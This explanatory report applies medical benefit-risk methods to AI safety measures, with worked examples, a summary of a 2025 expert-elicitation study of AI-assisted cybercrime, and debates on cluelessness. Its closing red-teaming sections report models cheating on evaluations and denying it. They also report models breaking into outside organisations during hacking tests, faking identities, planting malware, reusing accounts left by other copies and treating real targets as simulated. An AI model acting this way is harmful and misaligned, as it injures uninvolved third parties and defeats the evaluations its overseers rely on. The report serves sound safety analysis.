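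Suppose a company gives 100 points to cutting service outages from ten a year to none, and 50 points to cutting leaked records from 1,000 to none. Each outage is then worth 10 points and each leaked record 0.05, so an outage is as bad as 200 leaked records. If the organiser had set the worst case at 10,000 leaked records and participants had still given it 50 points, an outage would be as bad as 2,000 leaked records. The method assumes that people adjust their points to the size of the swing, but they may instead report how important privacy seems to them in general.

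Asking people directly how important each criterion is, without giving ranges, makes this problem worse. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* describes a study in which 25 Russian healthcare decision-makers used both methods a week apart and ranked the criteria differently. Adding up the points also assumes that each harm is equally bad whatever the level of the others, which is false if, say, an outage does far more damage when the backups are gone too.

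The choice of participants can also distort the answer. In *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, the weights came from 22 South Korean professionals. Six worked for companies involved with COVID-19 vaccines, and the other 16 were the only physicians who responded out of 54 invited. *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products* reports no clear consensus on which weighting system is best.

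### Deciding without a fixed weight

Ghabri's *Emerging Good Practices for Quantitative Benefit-Risk Assessment* recommends explicit weights for decisions that depend on people's preferences and that clinical judgement can't settle. Checking whether the weights would affect the decision is therefore a useful first step.

The simplest check is whether one option dominates another, meaning that it is no worse on any harm and better on at least one. A measure with a countervailing risk can't dominate its baseline, but one version of the measure can dominate another. If two test environments reveal the same flaws at the same cost and one is harder for a model to escape, evaluators can choose that one without weighting the harms.

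The break-even weight is the weight on endometrial cancer at which tamoxifen's harms would equal its benefits. For 45-year-old women in the tamoxifen table, leaving endometrial cancer out, the drug prevents 6.5 more weighted events per 1,000 women than it causes. It also causes about 1.5 endometrial cancers, so the break-even weight is 6.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.3. Doctors and patients may disagree about whether an endometrial cancer is half or twice as bad as an invasive breast cancer, but few would say it is more than four times as bad. In the prevention trial, 52 of the 53 invasive endometrial cancers among women taking tamoxifen were at the earliest stage. Even at two endometrial cancers per 1,000 women, the top of AHRQ's range, the break-even weight is 3.25. The drug therefore helps these women on balance, although nobody knows the true weight.

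At age 55, the result of the same calculation depends on the weight given to endometrial cancer. The drug causes 12 endometrial cancers and otherwise prevents 8 more weighted events than it causes, so the break-even weight is 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.67. With Gail and colleagues' weight of 1, the drug does more harm than good. A woman who thinks an endometrial cancer caught early is half as bad as an invasive breast cancer would reach the opposite conclusion, and both views are reasonable. At 75, the drug does net harm even if endometrial cancer is given no weight.

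These calculations hold the other weights fixed. If people also disagree about how much weight to give strokes, the analyst has to find the combinations of weights at which net risk is zero. The matter is settled only if all reasonable combinations fall on the same side of that boundary.

Another approach is to rank whole outcomes. For a blood thinner, researchers might rank each patient's year from best to worst as no event, an event without disability, a disabling event or death. They then calculate the chance that a randomly chosen treated patient did better than a randomly chosen untreated one, counting ties as half. A result above 50% favours the treatment. People have to agree only on the order of the outcomes, but the method ignores how far apart they are. Suppose that 10 people in 100 suffer a minor injury without a safety measure, and that with it nobody does but two people die.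 The chance of doing better with the measure is

0.98 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 54%,

so the ranking favours a measure that most people would reject.

### Weights for AI harms

| Harm | Possible unit | Main difficulty in setting a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost | Dollars | The same loss hurts a poor person more than a rich one |
| Deaths | Deaths or years of life lost | People disagree about whether age matters, and about how much to spend on preventing a death |
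| Loss of privacy | People whose data leaks | The damage depends on what the data contains and who gets it |
| Weakened human oversight | Perhaps hours without a working way to stop the system | Most of the damage comes from other events that it makes more likely |
| Extinction | Change in probability | It has never happened, and it would affect everyone alive and all future generations |

Medicine's methods carry over best to the first three. Disability-adjusted life years can put deaths and injuries on one scale, and choice experiments could provide rough weights for money and privacy. Often a break-even weight will be enough. Suppose a company requires identity documents before giving anyone access to a powerful model. The rule prevents $2 million of fraud a year, but there is a 1% yearly chance that thieves steal the documents of 100,000 people, or 1,000 people a year on average. The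 rule breaks even if the harm to each person is equivalent to losing $2,000. Many people would put the harm well below that, so the rule probably helps. If it prevented only $100,000 of fraud, the break-even weight would be $100 per person, and it would be much less clear whether the rule helps.

Weakened oversight is easy to count twice. If a day without a working off switch raises the chance of a $10 million accident by one in 1,000, it adds $10,000 to the expected loss, and the analyst shouldn't add a separate penalty for the same accident. But some people think human control matters even if nothing goes wrong, just as they would object to a dictator who governed well. For them, the loss of control is a further harm, which may be on a par with a sum of money without being equal to any particular sum. Chang insists that every comparison is made in some respect. "Which is worse for users'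 finances?" and "Which is worse for human control?" may therefore have clear answers even if "Which is worse?" does not, and an analyst can report those answers separately.

Nearly everyone would rank extinction as worse than a data leak or a financial loss, so these harms can be compared, but extinction is so large that even a tiny change in its probability can outweigh all the other harms in the total. About 8 billion people are alive, so even if only their deaths count, a one-in-a-million rise in the chance of extinction is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths. If a safety measure prevents 500 deaths from ordinary accidents, a rise of one in 16 million cancels the whole benefit. If future generations also count, an even smaller rise would cancel it. A guess about such a tiny change can also favour a measure, since anyone who asserts that the measure lowers the chance of extinction by one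 in a million can use that claim to justify thousands of deaths.

Other irreversible harms can have a similar effect. A company can often restore a deleted database within a week, but if people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, the damage could continue every year. Such a harm therefore weighs more when the analyst counts more years.

### Should catastrophe be a separate constraint?

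A developer can keep a catastrophic harm from dominating the total by handling it as a separate constraint. The developer would first reject any option that pushes the probability of catastrophe above a set limit, then choose the remaining option with the lowest net risk from ordinary harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ideas from James Griffin that resemble strict and moderate versions of this rule. In "trumping", any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another, while in "discontinuity", only a large enough amount does. Both are compatible with measuring the two values exactly, so a supporter of the constraint doesn't have to claim that extinction can't be compared with other harms.

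Supporters can argue that averaging suits losses that recur. A company that causes many small accidents can compensate the victims and learn from its mistakes, but nobody could do either after extinction. Critics can answer that probabilities still matter when a choice comes only once. People accept a slightly higher chance of death whenever they drive somewhere for pleasure, and most of them don't seem irrational. The supporters' best reply is that drivers consent to most of that risk for themselves, while an AI developer would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone. This is a good reason to demand a very large benefit before accepting the risk, but it doesn't show that no benefit could be large enough.

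A constraint also protects against wishful thinking. A developer eager to launch a product can usually imagine benefits that outweigh a small chance of disaster, and a limit set in advance removes the temptation to do so. Critics can object that comparing a risk with a limit requires the same uncertain estimate as putting it in a sum. Supporters can respond by replacing the limit with rules about observable conditions, such as never running a dangerous model without a working way to shut it down. Such rules are easier to check, but they may miss some dangers and forbid some harmless work.

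Critics can also object that a limit implies a weight. A developer that rejects a measure that would save 500 lives because it raises the chance of extinction by one in a million is treating extinction as at least as bad as 500 million deaths. Supporters can accept this and still prefer a limit because it is harder to adjust halfway through a calculation. That is a fair defence, but the developer should still work out what weight the limit implies and whether that weight is reasonable.

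The most serious objection is that a ban on raising any catastrophic risk would rule out some measures that reduce the total. In the earlier example, more controllable AI raised the chance of catastrophic misuse but lowered the chance of an AI takeover by more. Supporters can answer this objection by applying the limit to the total, but developers then still have to subtract one catastrophic risk from another. In some cases every option exceeds the limit, including doing nothing, and the only sensible choice is usually the option with the lowest total. Small increases also add up, so the limit has to cover a developer's combined decisions over some period rather than each decision separately.

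With these changes the constraint is more defensible than a single sum. Developers would net catastrophic risks and ordinary harms separately, and no amount of money saved could justify exceeding the limit. If two options differ in catastrophic risk by less than anyone can estimate, and neither breaks a rule that stands in for the limit, developers should choose the one with less ordinary harm.

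## Handling uncertainty, including uncertainty about the sign

A net risk calculation produces a single number, but every input is an estimate. To show how far that number could be wrong, epidemiologists give each uncertain input a probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of each possible value. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the net risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of results below zero is the probability of net benefit.

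The company that makes its AI agents back up files before deleting them has a best estimate that the rule prevents 80 data losses a year and causes six extra leaks, each five times as bad as a loss, for a net risk of −50. If both figures follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 for the losses and 3 for the leaks, the probability of net benefit is about 99%. It falls to about 72% if a leak is ten times as bad as a loss. Harm weights are also uncertain, but they are partly value judgements, so repeating the simulation for each weight is clearer than drawing the weight at random.

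The draws also have to reflect correlations between inputs. If the company's engineers set up the backups carelessly, the rule will probably prevent fewer losses and cause more leaks. Independent draws would rarely combine these two bad results, so net risk would look more certain than it is.

A simulation reflects only the uncertainties that the analyst includes. For instance, the confidence interval in Singer and colleagues' warfarin study does not account for the possibility that doctors withheld the drug from patients who were likely to bleed. An analyst who worries about this bias has to add a distribution for its size.

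### When the mean and the odds disagree

Suppose a company is considering a switch that lets any engineer halt all its AI agents at once. There is a 10% chance that the agents have a hidden fault, in which case the switch would prevent 40 outages a year. If they don't, its only effect is that engineers sometimes press it by mistake, which causes two outages a year. The mean net risk is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 40 = −2.2 outages a year,

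which favours the switch, although there is a 90% chance that it does harm.

The mean is the better guide for a company that makes many such decisions. With 50 unrelated safeguards of this kind, the chance that they prevent more outages than they cause is about 89%. Following the mean for a single decision is also reasonable if the likely harm is small, such as the two outages here. But the mean depends heavily on the 10% chance of a fault, which is probably the least certain number in the example. If that chance is below 4.8%, the switch does harm on average.

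The probability of net benefit can be misleading too. A measure with a 95% chance of preventing two outages and a 5% chance of causing 60 will very likely help, but on average it causes 1.1 more outages than it prevents. An analyst should therefore report both the probability of net benefit and the expected net effect.

### When nothing has happened yet

When a harm has never occurred in testing, the number of trials still limits how common it can be. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

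(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

By the statistical rule of three, if an event never occurs in 100,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3 in 100,000, or about one in 33,000. A company whose agents perform 10 million tasks a year could still have up to 300 such events annually. Lowering the bound to one event a year would take 30 million trials without an event.

The same rule applies to years. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that there is little data on harm from AI, but that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their risk. The bound is loose, because twenty years without an attack would be compatible with a yearly chance of up to 15%.

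Trials are often less independent than they look. If the 100,000 trials consist of 100 tasks repeated 1,000 times each, and a model that handles a task safely once always does so, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%. This especially affects counts of evaluation runs, because repeating a test takes much less work than writing a new one.

The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose 1% of real tasks involve a tool that the testers never gave the model. The trials set no limit on the rate of harm in those tasks, so the overall rate could be about 1%, more than 300 times the calculated bound. A new version of the model, an attacker who changes tactics, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates the same problem, and more trials under the old conditions would not solve it.

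### Asking experts: the 2025 models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Analysts who have no events to count often use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates and how confident they are in each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to do this for AI misuse in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They object that AI companies usually test whether a model has reached some level of ability and then add safeguards, without measuring how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

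They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each,

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting into a network and then gaining more access within it. In the baseline, AI gives attackers negligible help. The baseline figures come from historical data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model.

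Murray and colleagues tied the inputs for estimating AI's "uplift", or how much it adds, to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. Estimators judged, for example, how many more attackers there would be if AI could solve a puzzle of a given difficulty. Neither benchmark covers social engineering (deceiving people into giving up access), so the estimates for phishing depend on extrapolation.

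Nine human experts estimated the inputs for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their estimates. This scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to play five different experts.

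The model combines the experts' estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws every input from that expert's distributions, multiplies them and repeats. Drawing every input from the same expert keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. Mixing them with an optimist's low ones would make the result look too certain.

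For quantities such as damage, the mean of each distribution is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6,

where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If an attack most likely costs $1 million but could cost anything from $200,000 to $12 million, the mean is $2.7 million. An analyst who used only best guesses would put the damage at less than half of that.

With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It was higher still with an AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increases.

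In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, October 2025 AI seemed to reduce the damage. The AI estimators' explanation was that the AI might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the example above, lowering the highest value from $12 million to $3 million cuts the mean from $2.7 million to $1.2 million without changing the most likely value. So at least part of the apparent reduction seems to come from the shape of the ranges, which could also change the sign of a net risk.

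The results generally became more spread out as the assumed AI became more capable. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts' mean increase was above the 75th percentile of their distribution, because a few very high values pulled it up. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not reduce the total uncertainty much.

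Human and AI estimates of probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the AI estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the AI's estimate of each of three quantities is half the humans', the product is an eighth as large. The humans' estimate of the total increase in damage could be more than ten times the AI's.

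The AI estimators also differed less from one another, perhaps because one model simulated all five experts. They sometimes predicted less damage when attackers had a more capable AI, which makes little sense. The humans made mistakes too. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but if it is the humans, the other eight scenarios probably understate the danger.

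Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers have unrestricted use of AI. The second assumption matters for net risk because many safeguards are meant to limit access. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past these safeguards. The models could then estimate how much a safeguard reduces the target risk, although an analyst would still have to allow for attackers who switch to another AI.

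### What a study is worth

A company that is unsure whether a measure helps can study it first. The study is valuable only if it might change the decision. With everything in the same unit,

value of a study = expected net benefit of choosing after the result − expected net benefit of the best choice now − cost − harm.

In the example of the halt switch, the best choice now is to install it, which prevents 2.2 outages a year on average. A perfect study would reveal whether the agents have the fault. The company would install the switch only if they did, and would prevent 0.1 × 40 = 4 outages a year on average. The perfect study is therefore worth 1.8 outages a year before its cost and harm. Less accurate studies are worth less:

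| Faults the study detects | False alarms | Outages prevented per year | Value before cost and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 10% | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.2 | 0 |

The last study provides information, but it would not change this decision. Even if it finds no fault, the remaining chance of one is high enough that the company should install the switch anyway.

Suppose the 80% study involves deliberately provoking the agents and causes one outage. If the company will replace its agents after a year, the study does slightly more harm than good. If it will keep them for five years, the benefit is about four outages avoided, and the study is worth doing provided it doesn't cost too much.

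The formula tends to undervalue unexpected discoveries. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that experiments to learn what its actions cause. The agent values an experiment only by the explanations it already considers possible, even if surprises have repeatedly forced it to abandon earlier ones. In the example, a study might reveal that thieves could use the switch to shut the company down. That could be the study's most useful finding, but it adds nothing to the calculated value if nobody thought of it beforehand.

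### Could safety work do more harm than good?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has doubts that extend beyond the particular measures discussed so far. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin asked whether anyone could be 60% confident that an AI safety project would do good, or only 51%. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", though still slightly favourable.

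Karnofsky's example was research on detecting AI systems that scheme against people. This research might draw effort away from a better approach, create false confidence, or help a malicious person control an AI. Karnofsky was judging projects by their effects on billions of years of history, and agreed that 60/40 is more reasonable for someone with a narrower aim. A developer that wants to know whether a safeguard will reduce break-ins next year therefore has much less reason to doubt the sign.

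The odds also don't measure how much good or harm a project would do. A project with a 51% chance of doing a lot of good and a 49% chance of doing slight harm is an excellent bet. The halt switch was worth installing with only a 10% chance of doing good.

Wiblin objected that doubling all safety work would surely have a better than 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If 10,000 independent projects of equal size each have a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, the chance that they do good overall is about 98%. But errors don't cancel out if the projects share a mistake. For example, if they all make AI easier to control, and that turns out to be harmful, adding projects makes things worse.

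*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) lists the main ways AI safety work could backfire. The table's right-hand column is a rough judgement and is not part of Schmied's list.

| Possible backfire | Could more data remove the doubt? |
|---|---|
| Bad regulation concentrates power, spreads dangerous tools or raises the risk of war | Partly, from the effects of earlier laws, but there are few comparable cases |
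| Activism turns people against the cause | Largely, with polls and randomised trials of messages |
| Preventing an AI takeover makes a human one more likely, which could be worse | Only for the probabilities; which is worse is partly a moral question |
| Attempts to control AI systems make them hostile | Partly, but experiments on current models may not apply to later ones |
| AI systems have interests of their own, and control harms them | Probably not, because behaviour alone may not show whether a system can suffer |
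| Weak safety work creates false confidence | Largely, by comparing developers' confidence with later failures |
| The field loses integrity as it grows and becomes more professional | Partly, but integrity is hard to measure |
| Safety work speeds up AI progress | Partly, by tracing which methods developers adopted, but not what they would have done otherwise |

Schmied thinks concern about AI safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but still puts the chance that safety work has so far done more good than harm at perhaps 60%, and has little confidence in that figure.

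*Quotes*, a collection of similar warnings, includes Wei Dai's argument that solving only the safety problems company leaders can see leaves less time to solve the ones they overlook. Leaders will delay a release until someone solves the problems they see, so solving those brings the release forward. Companies could partly test this by recording which unsolved problems had delayed a release.

In the same collection, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, says that a small number of AI companies would be easier to regulate and could coordinate more easily, but would also hold a great deal of power. Wiblin adds that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two. Suppose that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would halve that chance but raise the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by five percentage points. Someone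 who puts the initial chance of losing control at one in two would then estimate that the policy lowers the total risk by 20 percentage points, while someone who puts it at one in 1,000 would estimate that the policy raises the total by almost 5. The benefit and harm cancel out at an initial chance of 10%.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can judge an action by its total consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across a road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change when couples conceive and therefore which children they have. Those children affect others for thousands of years. The effects don't fade, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to add or remove one unit of value, the total is typically around 100 units above or below zero, far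 more than the value of the help.

Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better. But helping can still be better in expectation. There is no more reason to think that it leads to the better set of children than to think the opposite, so the two possibilities get equal probability and cancel out in the expected value comparison. James Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which can give contradictory answers. For example, the chance that a book of unknown colour is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if the options are ten possible colours. Greaves accepts that the principle needs limits, but thinks it works well enough in the old lady's case.

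Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and considers it harmless. "Complex" cluelessness, which is more serious, arises when there are reasons to expect large, systematic effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Better control of AI is a plausible case, since it could prevent an AI takeover but could also help a dictator. Not knowing which effect is larger doesn't justify assuming that they cancel.

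DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, goes further, with an argument from "unawareness", which means having only a vague idea of some possible outcomes and no idea at all of others. It has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could take every consequence into account, would assign it a higher expected value.
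2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too vague, there are no such grounds.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of their actions is that vague.

If all three are true, impartial concern for everyone who will ever live gives no reason to prefer one action over another. DiGiovanni thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

Whether a project has a positive or negative net effect can depend on the value assigned to a single outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project lowers the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points, and raises the chance of a future in which people govern well and the chance of extinction by one point each. If extinction has a value of 0, a future run by AI 0.5, and the well-governed future 2, the project adds 0.01 × 2 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 in expected value. If the well-governed future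 is worth only 0.4, the project subtracts 0.006. DiGiovanni would say that choosing either value, or averaging them, is arbitrary.

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, replies that huge unseen consequences do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. The argument is convincing for simple cluelessness, but it doesn't show how to weigh known reasons that conflict.

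*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and William MacAskill, responds to unawareness more directly. It considers people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future and might have spread Christianity by force, because they had no idea how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill accept that people today may be in a similar position, but argue that this is a form of ordinary ignorance. They argue that a decision-maker can add a catch-all category for possibilities nobody has thought of and still choose rationally on the available evidence. They also think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

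DiGiovanni answers that any value for the catch-all category would be arbitrary. People also cannot assume that its good and bad contents cancel out, because each new discovery should change their view of what else they have missed. For example, if several recent discoveries all revealed ways for safety work to backfire, it would be odd to assume that the remaining unknowns were balanced.

Richard Ngo objects that people also have incomplete models of everyday decisions, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that everyday judgements have a record of success and concern causes that people understand reasonably well. This distinction is fair, but it also limits the unawareness argument, because developers have some experience of fixing software flaws and can check within months whether a fix worked. They have no such record for steering the distant future. The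 argument therefore has little force against a net risk figure for next year's break-ins, but considerable force against a precise figure for the effect on all future generations.

Research is a natural response to this much doubt, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest that it could do more good than acting directly, provided that later governments and donors use the results. Karnofsky is less sure about the value of keeping political options open, because nobody knows who will be in power or how they will use those options. DiGiovanni proposes testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered important new considerations at different rates, to see which methods remain reliable as such discoveries become more common. These tests could show how far to trust a forecast of what AI will do, but not whether a future run by people would be better than one run by AI.

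## Red-teaming that reveals dangerous capabilities

A test of hacking ability protects people only if it finds something that leads the developer to take action it would not otherwise have taken.

### What a test is worth

The expected benefit of a test is

benefit = *p* × *d* × *a* × *h*,

where *p* is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability, *d* the chance that the test finds it if so, *a* the chance that the finding changes a decision, and *h* the harm that the change prevents. This is a value-of-information calculation with the chance of acting on the result written out.

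Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into ordinary company networks unaided. The test would detect this ability 70% of the time (*d*), and the developer would act on a detection 50% of the time (*a*) by adding a safeguard that prevents 40 break-ins. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 40 = 2.8 break-ins prevented. Raising *d* to 90% increases the benefit to 3.6, while raising *a* to 90% increases it to 5.0. A developer that decides in advance how to respond to each possible result may therefore prevent more break-ins than one that builds a better test, and at less expense.

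A clean result can also do harm if it is wrong. In the example, there is a 6% chance (0.2 × 0.3) that the model has the ability and the test misses it. If a clean result leads the developer to drop an equally effective safeguard a quarter of the time, this causes 0.06 × 0.25 × 40 = 0.6 break-ins, and the benefit falls to 2.2. If the test finds a fraction *d* of dangerous abilities and the other numbers stay fixed, the benefit is 6*d* − 2, so a test that finds fewer than a third of them does more harm than good, even if nothing goes wrong while it runs.

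Red-teaming findings sometimes change decisions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and at first limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have restricted access without the tests.

Weaker evidence of a hazard can leave a decision unchanged. In September 2026 Anthropic described training two versions of its Mythos 5 model. Only one was trained on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it is blocked. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Staff also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

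The value of *d* is uncertain too, because models cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts a shortcut as cheating if the task's rules forbid it or it lies outside the task's scope. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models often failed to admit cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A model that looks up the answer may appear more dangerous than it is, and its developer may then restrict it unnecessarily. AISI reads transcripts by hand to catch cheating, which delays the results.

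### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company had found by 30 July, and the September assessment added a fourth. In all four, the model's task was to find secret information in a fictional company's systems. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

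AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of its agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in late July. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

| Tester | Consequences for outsiders | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models took credentials and user data from one company, ran malicious code on 15 systems, entered a security firm's database and broke into two other organisations' systems | Anthropic found the incidents in its own records, one of them about seven months later; the first two organisations it reached had noticed nothing | It paused hacking tests, notified those affected and agreed to an outside investigation |
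| OpenAI | Models took test answers from Hugging Face's production database and entered four accounts on other services | Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems; OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity | It deactivated the research model involved, tightened its controls and worked with Hugging Face on the investigation |
| AISI | An agent used fake identities to press a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code; the maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm | Security monitoring raised an alarm three days after the behaviour began | It ended every run within an hour and worked with GitHub, the site involved, to remove what the agents had left |

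The number of events is a poor guide to the damage. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new software in isolated environments to check it for malware. Anthropic considered the theft from one company's database the most serious consequence of its first three incidents.

Slow detection gives a model more time to act. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

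These break-ins transfer risk to organisations that never agreed to take part in a test, so their losses need a separate total.

### Two rates that differ by a factor of 2,900

Anthropic's first report covered six harmful runs in 141,006, or about 4.3 per 100,000. After finding a seventh, the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, which is about 2,900 times lower than the first rate, even though the number of known harmful runs had gone up.

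Neither figure measures the risk of running a hacking test. The 141,006 runs were hacking tests in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but the search had missed others with access. The 481 million transcripts included training episodes, many tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of subordinate agents. Dividing by all of them understates the risk, as would dividing the bleeds warfarin causes by a country's whole population, including people who never took it.

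Even the 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan flagged for closer review are the wrong denominator, because the scan looked for signs such as web addresses, which can appear in a transcript when the model has no way to visit them. The wide search still found no other case as severe, which makes it less likely that Anthropic missed many such cases.

A developer planning its next round of tests needs

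chance of harm per run = chance that the run can reach real systems × chance that the model does harm if it can.

Anthropic has not published the number of runs that could reach real systems. AISI's figures come closer to measuring how often such runs do harm, because its agents had internet access by design. Ten of its 122 runs (8.2%) included unauthorised action, about 1,900 times Anthropic's first rate. These were 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), with none among the other 44. If one run in 1,000 could reach real systems by mistake and 8.2% of those did harm, the overall rate would be about 8 per 100,000. That is the same order of magnitude as Anthropic's first rate, although AISI's tasks were different and some of its prompts were faulty.

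The runs were not independent either. Four of Anthropic's seven harmful runs were attempts at the same exercise, and all four attacked the same real company because it shared a name with the fictional target. The four incidents also took place in test environments from one outside partner. An analyst could reasonably count seven events, four or even one:

| Independent events | 95% interval for the expected number |
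|---|---|
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |

The top of the interval is about five times the bottom with seven events but more than 200 times the bottom with one, so a single event provides very little information about how often to expect another such failure.

One harmful run can also make later ones more likely, so doubling the number of runs could more than double the harm. An agent in AISI's test left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In Anthropic's four related runs, a model found user accounts that the company suspects other copies of the model had created.

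All these counts depend on voluntary disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report certain serious events. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A break-in during a test would therefore be exempt, however much damage it did.

### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

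Anthropic later built a simulated version of these exercises in which a model could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if, within the simulation, the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

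The gap is much too large to be due to chance, but the absolute rates are probably higher than ordinary testing would produce, because another AI system ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in only 21% of AISI's runs, which used the real internet. Nobody knows how often a real test gives a model both an impossible task and an open route to outsiders.

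In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. A model that attacks a company it knows is simulated might leave a real one alone. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this, so outsiders would get little protection from a model that spares only the targets it believes are real.

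The ratio between the models is more informative than the rates. If it carries over to real tests, replacing Mythos 5 with one of the newer models would cut the harm per run with access by about 60%. But the ratio also depends on the scenario. When Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of its production models, including Mythos 5, carried it out.

### Findings that are dangerous to know

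A red-team test can create a hazard without touching anyone's systems, because the finding may help attackers. The finding's danger depends on how many people rely on what the tester has learned to break.

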